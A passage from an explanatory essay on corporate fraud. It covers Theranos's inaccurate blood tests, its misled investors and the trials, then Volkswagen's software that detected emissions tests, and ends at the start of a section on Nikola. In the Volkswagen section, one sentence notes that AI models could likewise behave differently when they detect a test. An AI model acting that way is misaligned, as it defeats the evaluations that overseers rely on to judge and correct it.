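CMS also found "immediate jeopardy" to patients' health. The legal definition, quoted by G2 Intelligence, covers breaches that have caused serious harm or are likely to cause it at any time. The finding arose from haematology tests, which the Edison could not perform, so the laboratory must have been unsafe even when it used reliable machines from other companies. In one six-month period, 81 patients received haematology results without adequate quality control, according to Fortune (2016).

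The laboratory's management may help explain this. After Rosendorff resigned in November 2014, Theranos replaced him with Sunil Dhawan, Balwani's dermatologist, who visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours that year. In a 2016 letter, CMS held Dhawan responsible for all the deficiencies its inspectors had cited.

Holmes blamed the poor results on how staff had run the laboratory, not on the Edison. A sloppy laboratory can get bad results from a good machine, and the CMS report did not directly measure the Edison's accuracy. To find out how accurate it was, Kingshuk Das, whom Holmes hired as laboratory director in December 2015, reviewed the machine's records for 2014 and 2015. He found poor quality-control results across every test, and found that Theranos had several times sent out patients' results after the Edison had failed its checks. The machine had also produced prostate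 test results for women. Das told Holmes that the Edisons had apparently not worked properly "from the very beginning", and testified that they were unsuitable for patients.

The Ninth Circuit later held that parts of this testimony were expert opinion, which the trial judge should have checked for reliability before admitting it. It found the mistake harmless, partly because several other employees had described the same problems. Gangakhedkar and Gibbons complained before the Walgreens launch, so the failings of the patient laboratory cannot explain their complaints.

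In March 2016 Theranos voided every result the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015, about 50,000 to 60,000 in all. Holmes's lawyers called this "an abundance of caution", while Das testified that federal rules required it. A voided result is one the laboratory can no longer vouch for, though many of these may have been close to correct.

### The 2016 comparison with two large laboratories

The first independent study of Theranos's tests appeared that same month. *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* (Kidd, Schadt and Dudley, 2016) compared Theranos with Quest and LabCorp, the two leading independent laboratories in the United States. Sixty healthy adults in Phoenix, Arizona, gave blood over five days in July 2015. For each person, the researchers collected two sets of results from Theranos and six from each of the other laboratories. With 22 common tests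 included, the study produced more than 18,000 measurements.

Theranos marked 12.2% of its results as outside the normal range, compared with 8.3% at LabCorp and 7.5% at Quest, according to IndustryWeek's *Theranos Tests Less Reliable Than Standard Ones, Study Finds* (2016). The study's summary figure of 1.6 times more often compares the odds of an abnormal result, while the percentages differ by a factor of about 1.5. Theranos also failed to get a result from 2.2% of samples, which almost never happened at the other two.

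One of the clearest differences was in total cholesterol. Theranos's readings were 9.3% lower on average than other laboratories' readings, according to FDAnews' *Theranos Questions Findings That Cast a Shadow on its Tests*. Someone who measured 210 at another laboratory, slightly above the usual American threshold of 200, would measure about 190 at Theranos and appear to have no problem.

These results are worrying, but milder than the company's reputation might suggest. Dudley, the senior author, said in a statement from Mount Sinai, the hospital and medical school where the researchers worked, that most of the variation was within clinically accepted limits, but that several inaccurate results would have led to wrong medical decisions. Some of the difference may come from how the laboratories labelled results, because Kidd and colleagues used each laboratory's own definition of the normal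 range. A laboratory with narrower ranges will mark more people as abnormal even if it measures everyone correctly. The cholesterol gap is stronger evidence of a measurement problem because it is a difference in the readings themselves.

Theranos probably ran the study's finger-prick samples on the altered commercial analysers, not the Edison. It had stopped using the Edison by July 2015, and the Edison could never measure cholesterol. The study is therefore better evidence about small, diluted samples than about the Edison. It also provides little evidence of how well Theranos detected disease, since all the participants were healthy.

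### Patients who received false results

Three cases at Holmes's trial show how serious Theranos's errors could be. One woman's results indicated that she would miscarry when she was carrying a healthy baby. A man's results indicated late-stage prostate cancer, which he did not have. Another woman tested positive for HIV, but two later tests showed that she was not infected. The jury acquitted Holmes of defrauding patients, while a separate jury convicted Balwani of it.

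Doctors sometimes asked Theranos about results that made no sense. Rosendorff testified that the company often called on him to "come up with reasons other than test performance" and that he felt pressured to defend results he did not trust. Such explanations made it harder for doctors to discover that other patients were getting strange results too. Rosendorff refused and resigned when Holmes's brother, who also worked at Theranos, asked him to answer one more sceptical doctor.

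Every laboratory sends out some false results, so three cases are not enough to tell how often Theranos did. Theranos could not establish the scale of the problem in its own 2016 review either. Holmes later argued that a company database had held all the patients' results and quality-control data. When a grand jury demanded a working copy, prosecutors received one they could not open. Theranos shut down the original four days later, which made the data impossible to recover.

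In Arizona, where most of the Walgreens testing sites were, 75,217 people eventually got back $4.65 million in fees, or about $62 each.

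## Why nobody checked Theranos, and how it was exposed

Investors put more than $700 million into Theranos, according to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018). Axios' *SEC charges Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes with "massive fraud"* (2018) noted that they valued the company at $9 billion at one point. They invested without audited accounts or any independent study of the blood tests. Many asked very little, and some who asked good questions got false answers.

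### What Holmes and Balwani told investors

Theranos badly needed money. Its corporate controller testified that it had no revenue in 2012 or 2013 and lost $57 million the first year and $92 million the second. In November 2013, two months after the Walgreens launch, Balwani told Holmes that the company had $15 million left. It was spending up to $2 million a week, so it could have run out in less than eight weeks. Theranos sold new shares in two rounds, C-1 late that year and C-2 in 2014.

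Investors heard a different story, according to the Ninth Circuit. Lisa Peterson, who managed money for the family of Betsy DeVos, received documents that projected a profit of $230 million by the end of 2015. Brian Grossman of PFM testified that Holmes and Balwani told him Theranos had already earned $200 million from the Department of Defense. The profit was a forecast, but an auditor who looked for the military revenue would have found none.

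The SEC also alleged that Theranos claimed it would have more than $100 million of revenue in 2014, when the true figure was slightly over $100,000.

Theranos had discussed military uses of its device, but the armed forces never used it in the field. One obstacle, according to Carreyrou's *Bad Blood*, was that David Shoemaker, an army officer who dealt with medical regulation, objected to testing the device on soldiers without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He and Holmes agreed on a trial with leftover, anonymous blood samples, but Theranos never started it.

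Even so, several investors testified that Holmes and Balwani led them to believe the military was using the device. Some of her wording was careful. On a recorded call in December 2013, Holmes told investors that Theranos had been doing "a lot of work for special operations command" and had built a system that "can be used in remote areas". One investor, Bryan Tolbert, later testified that she had said on that call that the devices were on medical helicopters. The recording contains no such statement, and the Ninth Circuit treated his testimony as an honest mistake. His error shows how a listener can turn "can be used" into "is used". Another investor, Chris Lucas, testified that Holmes had told him the technology was in use on the battlefield. She could have said this in one of their many other conversations.

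The reports with drug companies' logos are harder to explain as careless talk. Theranos had done early studies with several drug companies and written favourable reports about its own device. Holmes admitted that she personally added the logos of Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough to some of these reports. She described them to Walgreens as independent validation by the drug companies, and investors received them too. None of the three companies had validated the technology or allowed her to use its logo. A Pfizer representative testified that Theranos had answered his technical questions evasively, and that the two companies did no meaningful business after 2008. Holmes testified that she had wanted to show the work was done in partnership with the drug companies, and that she wished she had handled it differently.

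Any investor could have discovered the truth about those reports by telephoning Pfizer.

### Who invested and who declined

About half of the money came from three families. The Waltons, heirs to the Walmart fortune, invested about $150 million, the media owner Rupert Murdoch about $125 million, and the DeVos family $100 million. Peterson testified that her office did not press Theranos too hard for fear of losing its invitation to invest. Daniel Mosley, a lawyer for the Theranos director Henry Kissinger, invested about $6 million and introduced Theranos to other wealthy families he advised.

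Lucas ran a venture fund, and his uncle had chaired the Theranos board. Cohen and colleagues report that Lucas had little insight into the company and invested in 2006 and 2013 largely because of his strong relationship with Holmes.

Some specialist investors looked more closely and declined to invest. According to *Bad Blood*, Holmes met partners at MedVenture Associates, a fund for medical technology, in the company's early days. They asked how her system differed from one Abaxis already sold. She could not answer and walked out. Google's venture fund considered Theranos years later. Its head, Bill Maris, told Business Insider in 2015 that there had been too much "hand-waving", so the fund sent an employee to Walgreens for a test. The employee expected a finger-prick but was asked for tubes of blood from a vein.

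Theranos also deceived PFM, a professional health care investor that put in about $96 million. PFM's managing partner noticed the same problem as Google's tester and asked about it, but Holmes and Balwani gave him the false explanation described earlier. Asking did not protect PFM because only Holmes and Balwani answered. The Google fund did not rely on their explanation.

### A board that could not outvote her

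Theranos's board tried to remove Holmes once, in 2008. *Bad Blood* reports that two senior employees told a director that her revenue forecasts were badly exaggerated, and the board decided to replace her as chief executive. When the directors called her in to tell her, she talked them out of it in about two hours. Within weeks she had fired both employees.

By the time the large investors arrived, the board could question Holmes but could no longer dismiss her or block a decision. In December 2013 Theranos had given each of her shares 100 votes, which left her with more than 99% of the total.

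Many of Theranos's directors were also poorly qualified to question its blood tests. The board included two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, a former defence secretary, William Perry, a former senator, Sam Nunn, and General James Mattis. Two directors had trained as doctors. Bill Frist, another former senator, had been a heart surgeon, and William Foege had led the federal Centers for Disease Control. But none of these people had run a company that made blood tests. Mattis testified that he had believed Theranos tested patients' blood on its own devices until he read otherwise in the press.

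A few laboratory experts on the board might not have saved Theranos, since Enron's directors understood accounting well and still failed to follow up their own questions. But the experts would at least have known which questions to ask, such as how the Edison performed in proficiency tests. Theranos's famous directors helped Holmes raise money, because investors assumed they had looked into the company.

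### Walgreens and the adviser it ignored

Walgreens did hire a consultant to examine Theranos when it was considering a partnership in 2010. Kevin Hunter, who knew the laboratory business, visited Theranos that August and asked to see its laboratory, Carreyrou writes, but Holmes refused. Hunter also proposed testing some of the visitors' blood and comparing the results with those of a nearby hospital, and Theranos turned that down too. He warned Walgreens that something was wrong. Holmes and Balwani objected to his questions, and Walgreens stopped bringing him to meetings.

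One of the executives in charge told Hunter that Walgreens could not risk losing a Theranos deal to its rival CVS and then finding out that the technology was real. The worry had some logic, because missing out on a working machine would have cost Walgreens far more than a failed pilot. But it was also a reason to run Hunter's comparison, which would have cost almost nothing.

Walgreens also had the reports with the drug companies' logos and a letter from scientists at Johns Hopkins University to rely on. The scientists had met Holmes, reviewed data that Theranos supplied, and called the technology "novel and sound". They had not tested a device, and their letter stated that it was not an endorsement. Walgreens eventually put $140 million into the partnership.

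Investors took the Walgreens partnership as evidence that the tests worked, because they assumed a large pharmacy chain would have checked them before selling them to its customers. Holmes and Balwani told investors the partnership was expanding, but a Walgreens representative testified that it was shrinking, partly because so many customers needed blood drawn from a vein. Walgreens sued Theranos in 2016 to recover its $140 million and reportedly settled for less than $30 million.

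### A gap between two regulators

To sell the Edison to hospitals, Theranos would have needed the FDA's permission, which required evidence that the device worked. Theranos avoided this by keeping every Edison in its own laboratory. The FDA had long maintained that it could regulate laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses, but in practice it mostly left them alone. Hospitals had developed many of these tests for rare diseases because no manufacturer would bother to sell one.

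CMS oversaw the laboratory. Its inspectors check things like staff qualifications, records and quality control, usually every two years. They do not decide whether a test is good enough for patients before it goes on sale. So Theranos could offer its tests to the public before any regulator had examined the machine.

This arrangement had limits. Theranos shipped its nanotainers from pharmacies to its laboratory, and after an inspection in 2015 the FDA ruled that they were uncleared medical devices. The FDA had cleared one Theranos test that July, for a herpes virus, and Holmes presented this as proof that the whole system worked.

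Laboratory-developed tests are still not subject to the FDA's normal requirements. In 2024 the agency issued a rule that would have phased those requirements in over four years. Laboratories sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down because Congress had not given the agency that power.

Scientists could not check the tests either. In February 2015 John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, wrote in the medical journal JAMA that he had found almost nothing about Theranos in the scientific literature, although newspapers and magazines had covered it widely. Holmes said the secrecy protected trade secrets. But a company can publish how accurate a test is without revealing how the machine works, and makers of diagnostic equipment routinely do.

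### How Theranos kept its staff quiet

Few employees could see the whole problem. Holmes kept the engineers and chemists in separate groups and discouraged them from talking to each other, so each group could assume that the other would fix the remaining faults. According to *Bad Blood*, the laboratory that tested patients' samples kept its commercial machines in a room that staff called Jurassic Park and the Edisons in another, called Normandy, which only some staff could enter. The company monitored employees' email, and everyone signed a confidentiality agreement.

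Employees who complained tended to leave, so the company lost its best-informed critics. Tyler Shultz, the grandson of board member George Shultz, emailed Holmes in early 2014 about the deleted readings and the proficiency tests. Balwani replied with a long message that insulted Tyler's grasp of statistics, and Tyler resigned. Erika Cheung left at about the same time. She and Tyler explained their concerns to George Shultz over dinner, but he did not believe them and stayed on the board.

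Theranos's main outside lawyer was David Boies, one of the best-known litigators in the United States. His firm took part of its fees in Theranos shares, and he later joined the board. In 2015, after the company learned that former employees were talking to a journalist, Tyler Shultz went to his grandfather's house to discuss it. Two of the firm's lawyers were waiting upstairs with a draft court order against him. He refused to sign anything, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence. A stranger handed Cheung a letter threatening to sue her. Because it was addressed to a house where she was staying temporarily, she concluded that someone had been following her.

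A confidentiality agreement can protect a real trade secret, such as the chemistry of a test, but it generally can't stop an employee from reporting a danger to a regulator. A recent graduate may not know that, and may not have $400,000 for legal fees.

### From a sceptical blogger to the front page

In December 2014 the New Yorker published a largely admiring profile of Holmes. It quoted her explanation of how the machine worked, which amounted to "a chemical reaction produces a signal that becomes a result". Adam Clapper, a pathologist in Missouri, thought the explanation was absurd and wrote so on his blog. People who already distrusted Theranos contacted him, including Richard Fuisz, an inventor the company had sued over a patent. Clapper passed the story to John Carreyrou, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal.

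Fuisz had a grudge and no direct knowledge, so Carreyrou needed insiders. A former laboratory director told him how few tests ran on the Edison, and Tyler Shultz and Cheung confirmed much of the account. Carreyrou and a doctor in Arizona each had their blood tested by both Theranos and LabCorp, and several of the results differed.

Murdoch controlled the Journal's parent company and had invested $125 million in Theranos. Holmes asked him more than once to intervene, and he replied that he left such matters to the editors. The Journal's first article, published on 15 October 2015, reported that the Edison handled only a small fraction of the company's tests and that some employees doubted its accuracy.

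Cheung had also written to CMS that September. Its inspectors arrived within days, and this time they knew what to look for. Walgreens ended the partnership in June 2016. In July, CMS revoked the laboratory's licence because of the inspectors' findings and barred Holmes from running a laboratory for two years. Theranos closed its laboratories that autumn.

Cohen and colleagues note that employees repeatedly raised the problems inside the company before going to outsiders, and that the Journal's reporting prompted the government's fraud investigation. The SEC charged Theranos, Holmes and Balwani in March 2018. Theranos and Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Holmes paid a $500,000 penalty, returned 18.9 million shares, gave up voting control and accepted a ten-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. Balwani fought the SEC's case. A grand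 jury indicted Holmes and Balwani in June, and Theranos dissolved in September.

### "Failure is not a crime"

Judge Edward Davila tried Holmes and Balwani separately because Holmes planned to testify that Balwani, with whom she had a relationship until 2016, had abused her. Balwani denied it. Holmes's trial came first, in late 2021, and she testified for seven days.

Holmes's lawyers argued that she had believed in the technology, and pointed out that she never sold her shares. They also argued that she had relied on scientists who told her it worked, and that sophisticated investors had taken a risk without researching the company properly. They said that "failure is not a crime". The prosecutor Jeff Schenk replied that Holmes had faced business failure and "chose fraud" instead.

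Holmes may well have believed in her invention. A juror, Wayne Kaatz, said afterwards that the jury thought she still did. But believing that the miniLab would one day run hundreds of tests does not explain why she told an investor about $200 million of military revenue. Relying on experts does not explain why she put Pfizer's logo on a report, since no scientist advised her to do so. She also testified that Balwani had not forced her to make the false statements in the case.

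As for the investors' poor homework, wire fraud does not require a careful victim. A lie can influence somebody who should have checked it.

The juries reached these verdicts in January and July 2022:

| Charges | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty | Guilty |
| Wire fraud against three C-1 investors | No verdict | Guilty |
| Wire fraud against three C-2 investors | Guilty | Guilty |
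| Conspiracy to defraud patients | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Wire fraud involving patients | Not guilty on three counts; prosecutors dropped a fourth | Guilty on four counts |

Holmes had dealt with investors herself, but patients had mostly seen advertisements and laboratory reports. Kaatz said the jurors regarded her as one step removed from the patients. Balwani ran the laboratory, and prosecutors tied him to the false results and to the purchase of advertising in Arizona. They also had a text in which he told Holmes, "I am responsible for everything at Theranos". The acquittals therefore don't mean the jury thought the tests were accurate.

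It is less clear why Holmes's jury could not agree about the C-1 investors. Cohen and colleagues suggest that Lucas's lack of checking helped the defence. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the jury convicted Holmes of defrauding Peterson's fund, and Peterson had not checked much either. The recorded call may also have mattered. Holmes's jury heard how carefully she had spoken to C-1 investors about the military, but prosecutors did not play the recording at Balwani's trial.

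Davila sentenced Holmes to 11 years and 3 months in prison and Balwani to 12 years and 11 months. He also ordered them to repay $452 million, with $54.5 million going to Walgreens and the supermarket chain Safeway and the rest to twelve investors.

### The appeals and the shorter sentence

*USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the appeals court's opinion of 24 February 2025, upheld both defendants' convictions and sentences and the order to repay $452 million. Besides the mistakes over expert testimony, the judges found that Davila should have considered what the investors' shares were still worth after the fraud came to light. They upheld the repayment order anyway because the investors had been unable to sell those shares. The court refused to rehear the case and issued a slightly amended opinion that December.

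Balwani then asked the Supreme Court to take his case. The Court's docket, *Ramesh Sunny Balwani, Petitioner v. United States* (2026), shows that the government waived its right to respond and that the justices scheduled the petition for their conference of 28 September 2026. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge* reported that they declined to hear it, so his convictions and his sentence of nearly 13 years stand.

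In January 2026, ABC News reported that Holmes had asked the Trump administration to commute her sentence (*Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence*, 2026). A commutation would shorten her time in prison without erasing her convictions, unlike the full pardon Trump gave Trevor Milton, founder of the truck company Nikola. She was still in prison that September, and no decision on her request appears to have become public since.

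Holmes did get a year off her sentence on other grounds. A 2023 change to the sentencing guidelines allows shorter terms for some first-time offenders, provided they did not personally cause "substantial financial hardship". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year* (2026) reproduces much of Davila's order of 26 March. Prosecutors argued that $450 million of losses was hardship by any standard. Davila disagreed, because the legal test is how a loss affects the person who suffers it. Every C-1 and C-2 investor had signed a statement that they could afford to lose the whole investment, and the government could not name one who had suffered hardship. One investor reported losing almost 15% of his net worth, but Davila did not think that was enough to show hardship.

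The investors' wealth, which had made it easy for them to skip the checks, also helped to shorten Holmes's sentence. Prosecutors objected that she had never accepted responsibility, had repaid very little and was advising her partner on raising money for a start-up that had its own diagnostic device. Judge Davila answered that her notoriety would bring close scrutiny to anything she did next, and he cut the sentence to 10¼ years.

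On 23 August 2027, Holmes is due to move to a halfway house, a supervised residence for people nearing the end of a prison sentence. The facility is the Austin Transitional Center in Del Valle, Texas, according to WPXI's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will transfer to halfway house in 2027* (2026).

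## Volkswagen's diesel engines, clean only during tests

Theranos got through an outside check by sending in results from other companies' machines, but Volkswagen passed its tests with its own cars. From 2009 to 2015, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that cleaned the exhaust properly during an official emissions test and far less thoroughly on the road. Volkswagen was one of the world's two largest carmakers, not a start-up running out of money. It had $33 billion in cash when it pleaded guilty in 2017, according to the Associated Press's *Volkswagen pleads guilty in US diesel emissions scandal* (2017).

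The fullest account is the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. Volkswagen accepted the statement as true, so it is stronger evidence than the SEC's complaint about Enron's broadband unit, which gave only the SEC's side. But it refers to the managers as "Supervisor A" to "Supervisor F", and none of them signed it, so it is an admission by the company and not proof against any of them.

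### Clean exhaust or a car that people would buy

A diesel engine compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel, and takes in more air than the fuel needs. This saves fuel, but the heat also makes nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help to form smog and fine particles. The catalyst in a petrol car breaks NOx down, but it can't do that in diesel exhaust, which contains too much leftover oxygen. Carmakers have three main remedies, and each has a drawback:

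- Exhaust gas recirculation sends some of the exhaust back into the engine to cool the combustion. It also produces more soot, which clogs the filter.
- A NOx trap stores the gas and has to burn extra fuel regularly to clear itself.
- Urea injection sprays a solution of urea and water, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust to turn NOx into nitrogen and water. The car needs an extra tank, and somebody has to refill it.

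American regulators adopted much stricter NOx limits in 1998 and made carmakers meet them in full from the 2007 model year. Volkswagen's diesels had to emit less than 0.07 grams of NOx a mile, about a quarter of what Europe allowed from 2009.

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a 2.0-litre diesel engine for an American launch that was important to its strategy. The supervisors realised they could not build an engine that both met the emissions limit and attracted enough customers, so they turned to software developed by Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that Audi's software was pure "cycle-beating" and could "absolutely not be used" in its current form for the American project.

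That autumn other engineers took their objections to a supervisor in charge of engine development, who told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. The dispute resumed at a meeting in October 2007, and the next supervisor also decided to go ahead. Six weeks later he emailed colleagues photographs of himself with the governor of California at an event promoting the cars as "green diesel".

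### How the car recognised a test

In an official test, the car runs on the rollers of a laboratory machine called a dynamometer. A driver follows a published schedule that sets the speed for every second. After 505 seconds of the main American city test, the car has covered about 3.6 miles. An ordinary driver might cover the same distance in the same time, but would be very unlikely to match the scheduled speed at every moment.

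Volkswagen's software checked for these standard patterns. If it found one, the car ran in what the engineers called "dyno mode", with its emission controls fully working. Otherwise it ran in "street mode", in which NOx emissions could reach 35 times the limit.

American law allows carmakers to use programs that reduce emission controls for certain reasons, such as starting the engine or protecting it from damage, but they must describe and justify each program to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A program is a defeat device if it weakens the controls in normal driving without such a reason, under conditions that the official test does not substantially cover. The EPA will not approve a car that has one.

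Audi's larger 3.0-litre engines used another defeat device, which injected less AdBlue on the road than in tests. An example with invented figures shows why a manufacturer would want this. An engine produces 0.70 grams of NOx a mile, and a full dose of AdBlue removes 90% of it, which leaves 0.07 grams, the legal limit. The full dose uses 2 litres every 1,000 miles, so the car needs a 20-litre tank to go 10,000 miles between services. With a 12-litre tank, it can inject only 60% of the dose over that distance. That removes about 54% of the NOx and leaves 0.32 grams a mile, more than four times the limit. If the car injects the full dose only in tests, it can pass with the smaller tank, which leaves the buyer more boot space.

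In 2012 parts began to fail on some customers' 2.0-litre cars. The engineers suspected that the parts were failing because the cars were staying in dyno mode on the road. That mode reduced emissions, but the exhaust system was not built to run in it for long.

They explained this to two supervisors in July 2012, with a document that showed how the software worked. Both told them to destroy the document. The engineers then made the software better at distinguishing tests from road driving. Cars would start in street mode and switch only when they recognised a test, and the software would also check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since it stays still during a dynamometer test. Some employees objected again, but a senior supervisor approved the change in April 2013.

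By then Volkswagen had put defeat devices in two generations of the 2.0-litre engine, and it used one in the third as well. Companies that fake a technology usually hope to make it work later, but nothing in the agreed facts suggests that anyone at Volkswagen was counting on a breakthrough that would soon make the software unnecessary.

### Three diesels on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, expected diesel cars sold in the United States to be cleaner than those sold elsewhere because the US limits were tougher, according to Reuters' *VW's clean diesel strategy unraveled by outside emissions tests*. It asked a centre at West Virginia University to measure some, and the tests exposed the gap, though neither group was looking for fraud. The centre proposed a budget of about $194,000. The eventual award was $69,387, according to the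 centre's slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) reported tests of a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 using a portable emissions measurement system, which rides in the car and samples exhaust at the tailpipe. The routes covered city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, a highway and a mountain road. One car also drove nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State (ICCT, *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*). Two went through official test cycles at a state laboratory in El Monte, California. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) gives the range of emissions for each Volkswagen.

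| Car | Main NOx control | NOx in the laboratory test | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | NOx trap | Within the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea injection | Within the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Urea injection | Not tested | Mostly within the limit, except on the mountain road |

The BMW was heavier and more expensive, but its results make it unlikely that the routes or the equipment caused the Volkswagens' readings. They also suggest that a diesel could come close to the American limit in normal use if its maker accepted the cost. The researchers measured the exhaust but did not examine the software, so they could not tell why the Volkswagens did so badly, and they did not accuse anyone of cheating.

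### Eighteen months of false explanations

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. A group of engineers began preparing answers for the EPA and the California Air Resources Board. In April they showed a supervisor what the fines per car might be if the regulators discovered the defeat device. Several supervisors then decided to hide the device while appearing to cooperate.

On 1 October, Volkswagen employees told California regulators that driving patterns and technical problems explained the high readings. In December the company began to recall about 500,000 American cars for new software. It had told regulators and customers that its updates that year would improve the cars, but they also added the steering-wheel check, which made the defeat device more precise in some cars that owners had brought in for repair.

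California's regulator tested the recall software in May 2015 and found that NOx had fallen somewhat but was still far too high on the road. Its engineers also designed a laboratory test that repeated one phase of the official test. NOx rose the longer the car ran in the laboratory, so the regulator no longer had to argue with Volkswagen about whether traffic and hills explained the high emissions.

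Audi misled the regulator as well. In March 2015 its employees said that the 3.0-litre cars did not have the same problem, and California approved the 2016 models the next day.

However, regulators threatened to withhold approval of the 2.0-litre cars for 2016, which would have stopped Volkswagen from selling them. On 18 August supervisors approved a script for continuing the deception at a meeting in California the next day. At the meeting, an employee disobeyed instructions and revealed that some cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer and on the road. On 3 September a supervisor formally admitted that there was a defeat device but pretended not to have known about it. The EPA announced the violation on 18 September.

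Between those two meetings, a Volkswagen lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should check what they had. Several took this as advice to delete files. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

In November, the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating with its 3.0-litre engines too. Volkswagen replied that the engines had no software "to alter emissions characteristics in a forbidden manner", but 17 days later Audi admitted that they had a defeat device. In all, about 585,000 cars sold in the United States had one.

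### Fines, deaths and convictions

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. The recommended fine under American sentencing guidelines was at least $17.1 billion. Prosecutors took off about 20% for cooperation and credited the company with $11 billion it had already agreed to spend on compensating owners and reducing pollution. That left a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. Volkswagen also paid $1.5 billion in civil penalties. RetailWire's *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Slammed With Prison Time Over $30 Billion Diesel Emissions Scandal* (2025) put the total cost to the company at more than $30 billion.

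The health effects are harder to measure because nobody can link a particular death to a particular car. Researchers estimate deaths by combining the extra NOx with models of how it spreads and how pollution affects death rates. A team from MIT and Harvard estimated in 2015 that the excess emissions in the United States since 2008 would cause about 59 early deaths, with a likely range of 10 to 150. Diesel cars are far more common in Europe, and a 2017 study led by MIT researchers estimated 1,200 early deaths there from cars Volkswagen sold in Germany alone.

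American prosecutors charged six executives and employees in January 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Automotive Fleet reported that all but one were believed to be in Germany, which does not normally send its citizens to the United States for trial. The main convictions in the two countries are these:

| Person | Position | Plea or verdict | Sentence |
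|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Diesel engineer | Guilty plea, United States, 2016 | 40 months in prison |
| Oliver Schmidt | Head of the American emissions compliance office | Guilty plea, United States, 2017 | 7 years in prison |
| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi | Guilty verdict after a confession, Munich, 2023 | 21 months, suspended, and a payment of €1.1 million |
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel engine development | Guilty verdict, Braunschweig, 2025 | 4½ years in prison |
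| Hanno Jelden | Head of drivetrain electronics | Guilty verdict, Braunschweig, 2025 | 2 years and 7 months in prison |

The Braunschweig court also gave two other former managers suspended sentences of 15 and 10 months, according to Euronews' *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reported that the scandal had cost drivers €2.1 billion. These verdicts were not yet final in late November 2026 because an appeal was pending, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselaffäre*.

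A fifth criminal trial opened in Braunschweig on 24 November 2026. It has six defendants, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026). Prosecutors allege that managers knew about the illegal software and failed to stop production and sales. The case covers more than nine million cars, and the court has scheduled hearings until December 2028. Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until September 2015, denies wrongdoing. His own fraud trial began in September 2024 but soon stopped because of his health.

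In October 2026 an appeals court in Celle ruled that shareholders' approval of Volkswagen's settlement with Stadler was invalid. He was to pay the company €4.1 million for damage of about €300 million attributed to him, according to Tageblatt's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026).

### Why the official test missed it

Regulators used a fixed test so that they could compare cars fairly, at the same speeds and temperatures, and so that carmakers would know what they were designing for. But a carmaker that knows the test conditions can design a car to be clean only during the test. Manufacturers ran most of the tests themselves. The EPA checked some of the results in its own laboratory, but it used the same standard cycles, so the software detected those checks too. More frequent or more careful testing of that kind would not have helped. Tests of AI models have the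 same weakness if the models behave differently when they detect a test.

The other safeguard, the duty to disclose any program that adjusted the emission controls, depended on the company's honesty. Portable equipment could have exposed the gap, but American regulators had used it mainly on heavy trucks. The West Virginia study was cheap, so cost does not explain why nobody had done one sooner. The university team's own slides, CAFEE (2019), acknowledge that "serendipity played a major role".

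Road tests also have a weakness, because no two drives are the same. Fiat Chrysler raised this after the same university centre tested two of its diesels, apparently for lawyers suing the company. Automotive Testing Technology International published the company's complaint that the centre would not discuss which road results, if any, could be compared with the EPA's laboratory procedures. Hills, cold weather and lawful engine protection can all raise NOx.

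A large gap between road and laboratory emissions is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove cheating. ICCT (2014) gathered road measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and found that NOx emissions averaged about seven times the European limit. In July 2026 a London court largely rejected claims that Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan had used defeat devices, though it found limited breaches (Gulf News, *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*).

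A week after it exposed Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests they could not predict. Europe had already been planning a road test, and introduced one for new models in September 2017. At first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road, to allow for variation between drives.

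## Nikola's truck, filmed rolling downhill

In December 2016 Trevor Milton, the founder of an American start-up called Nikola, stood on a stage beside a truck that could not drive and told the audience that it "fully functions and works". Nikola had still not sold a truck or any fuel when it went public in June 2020. Within a week, Milton's shares were worth about $8.5 billion.

Much of the detail comes from the SEC's *Complaint* (2021) and the Justice Department's indictment, which present the government's side. A jury later convicted Milton on three of four charges, though the verdict doesn't confirm every detail. Nikola conceded some of the most important facts.

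### A truck without motors

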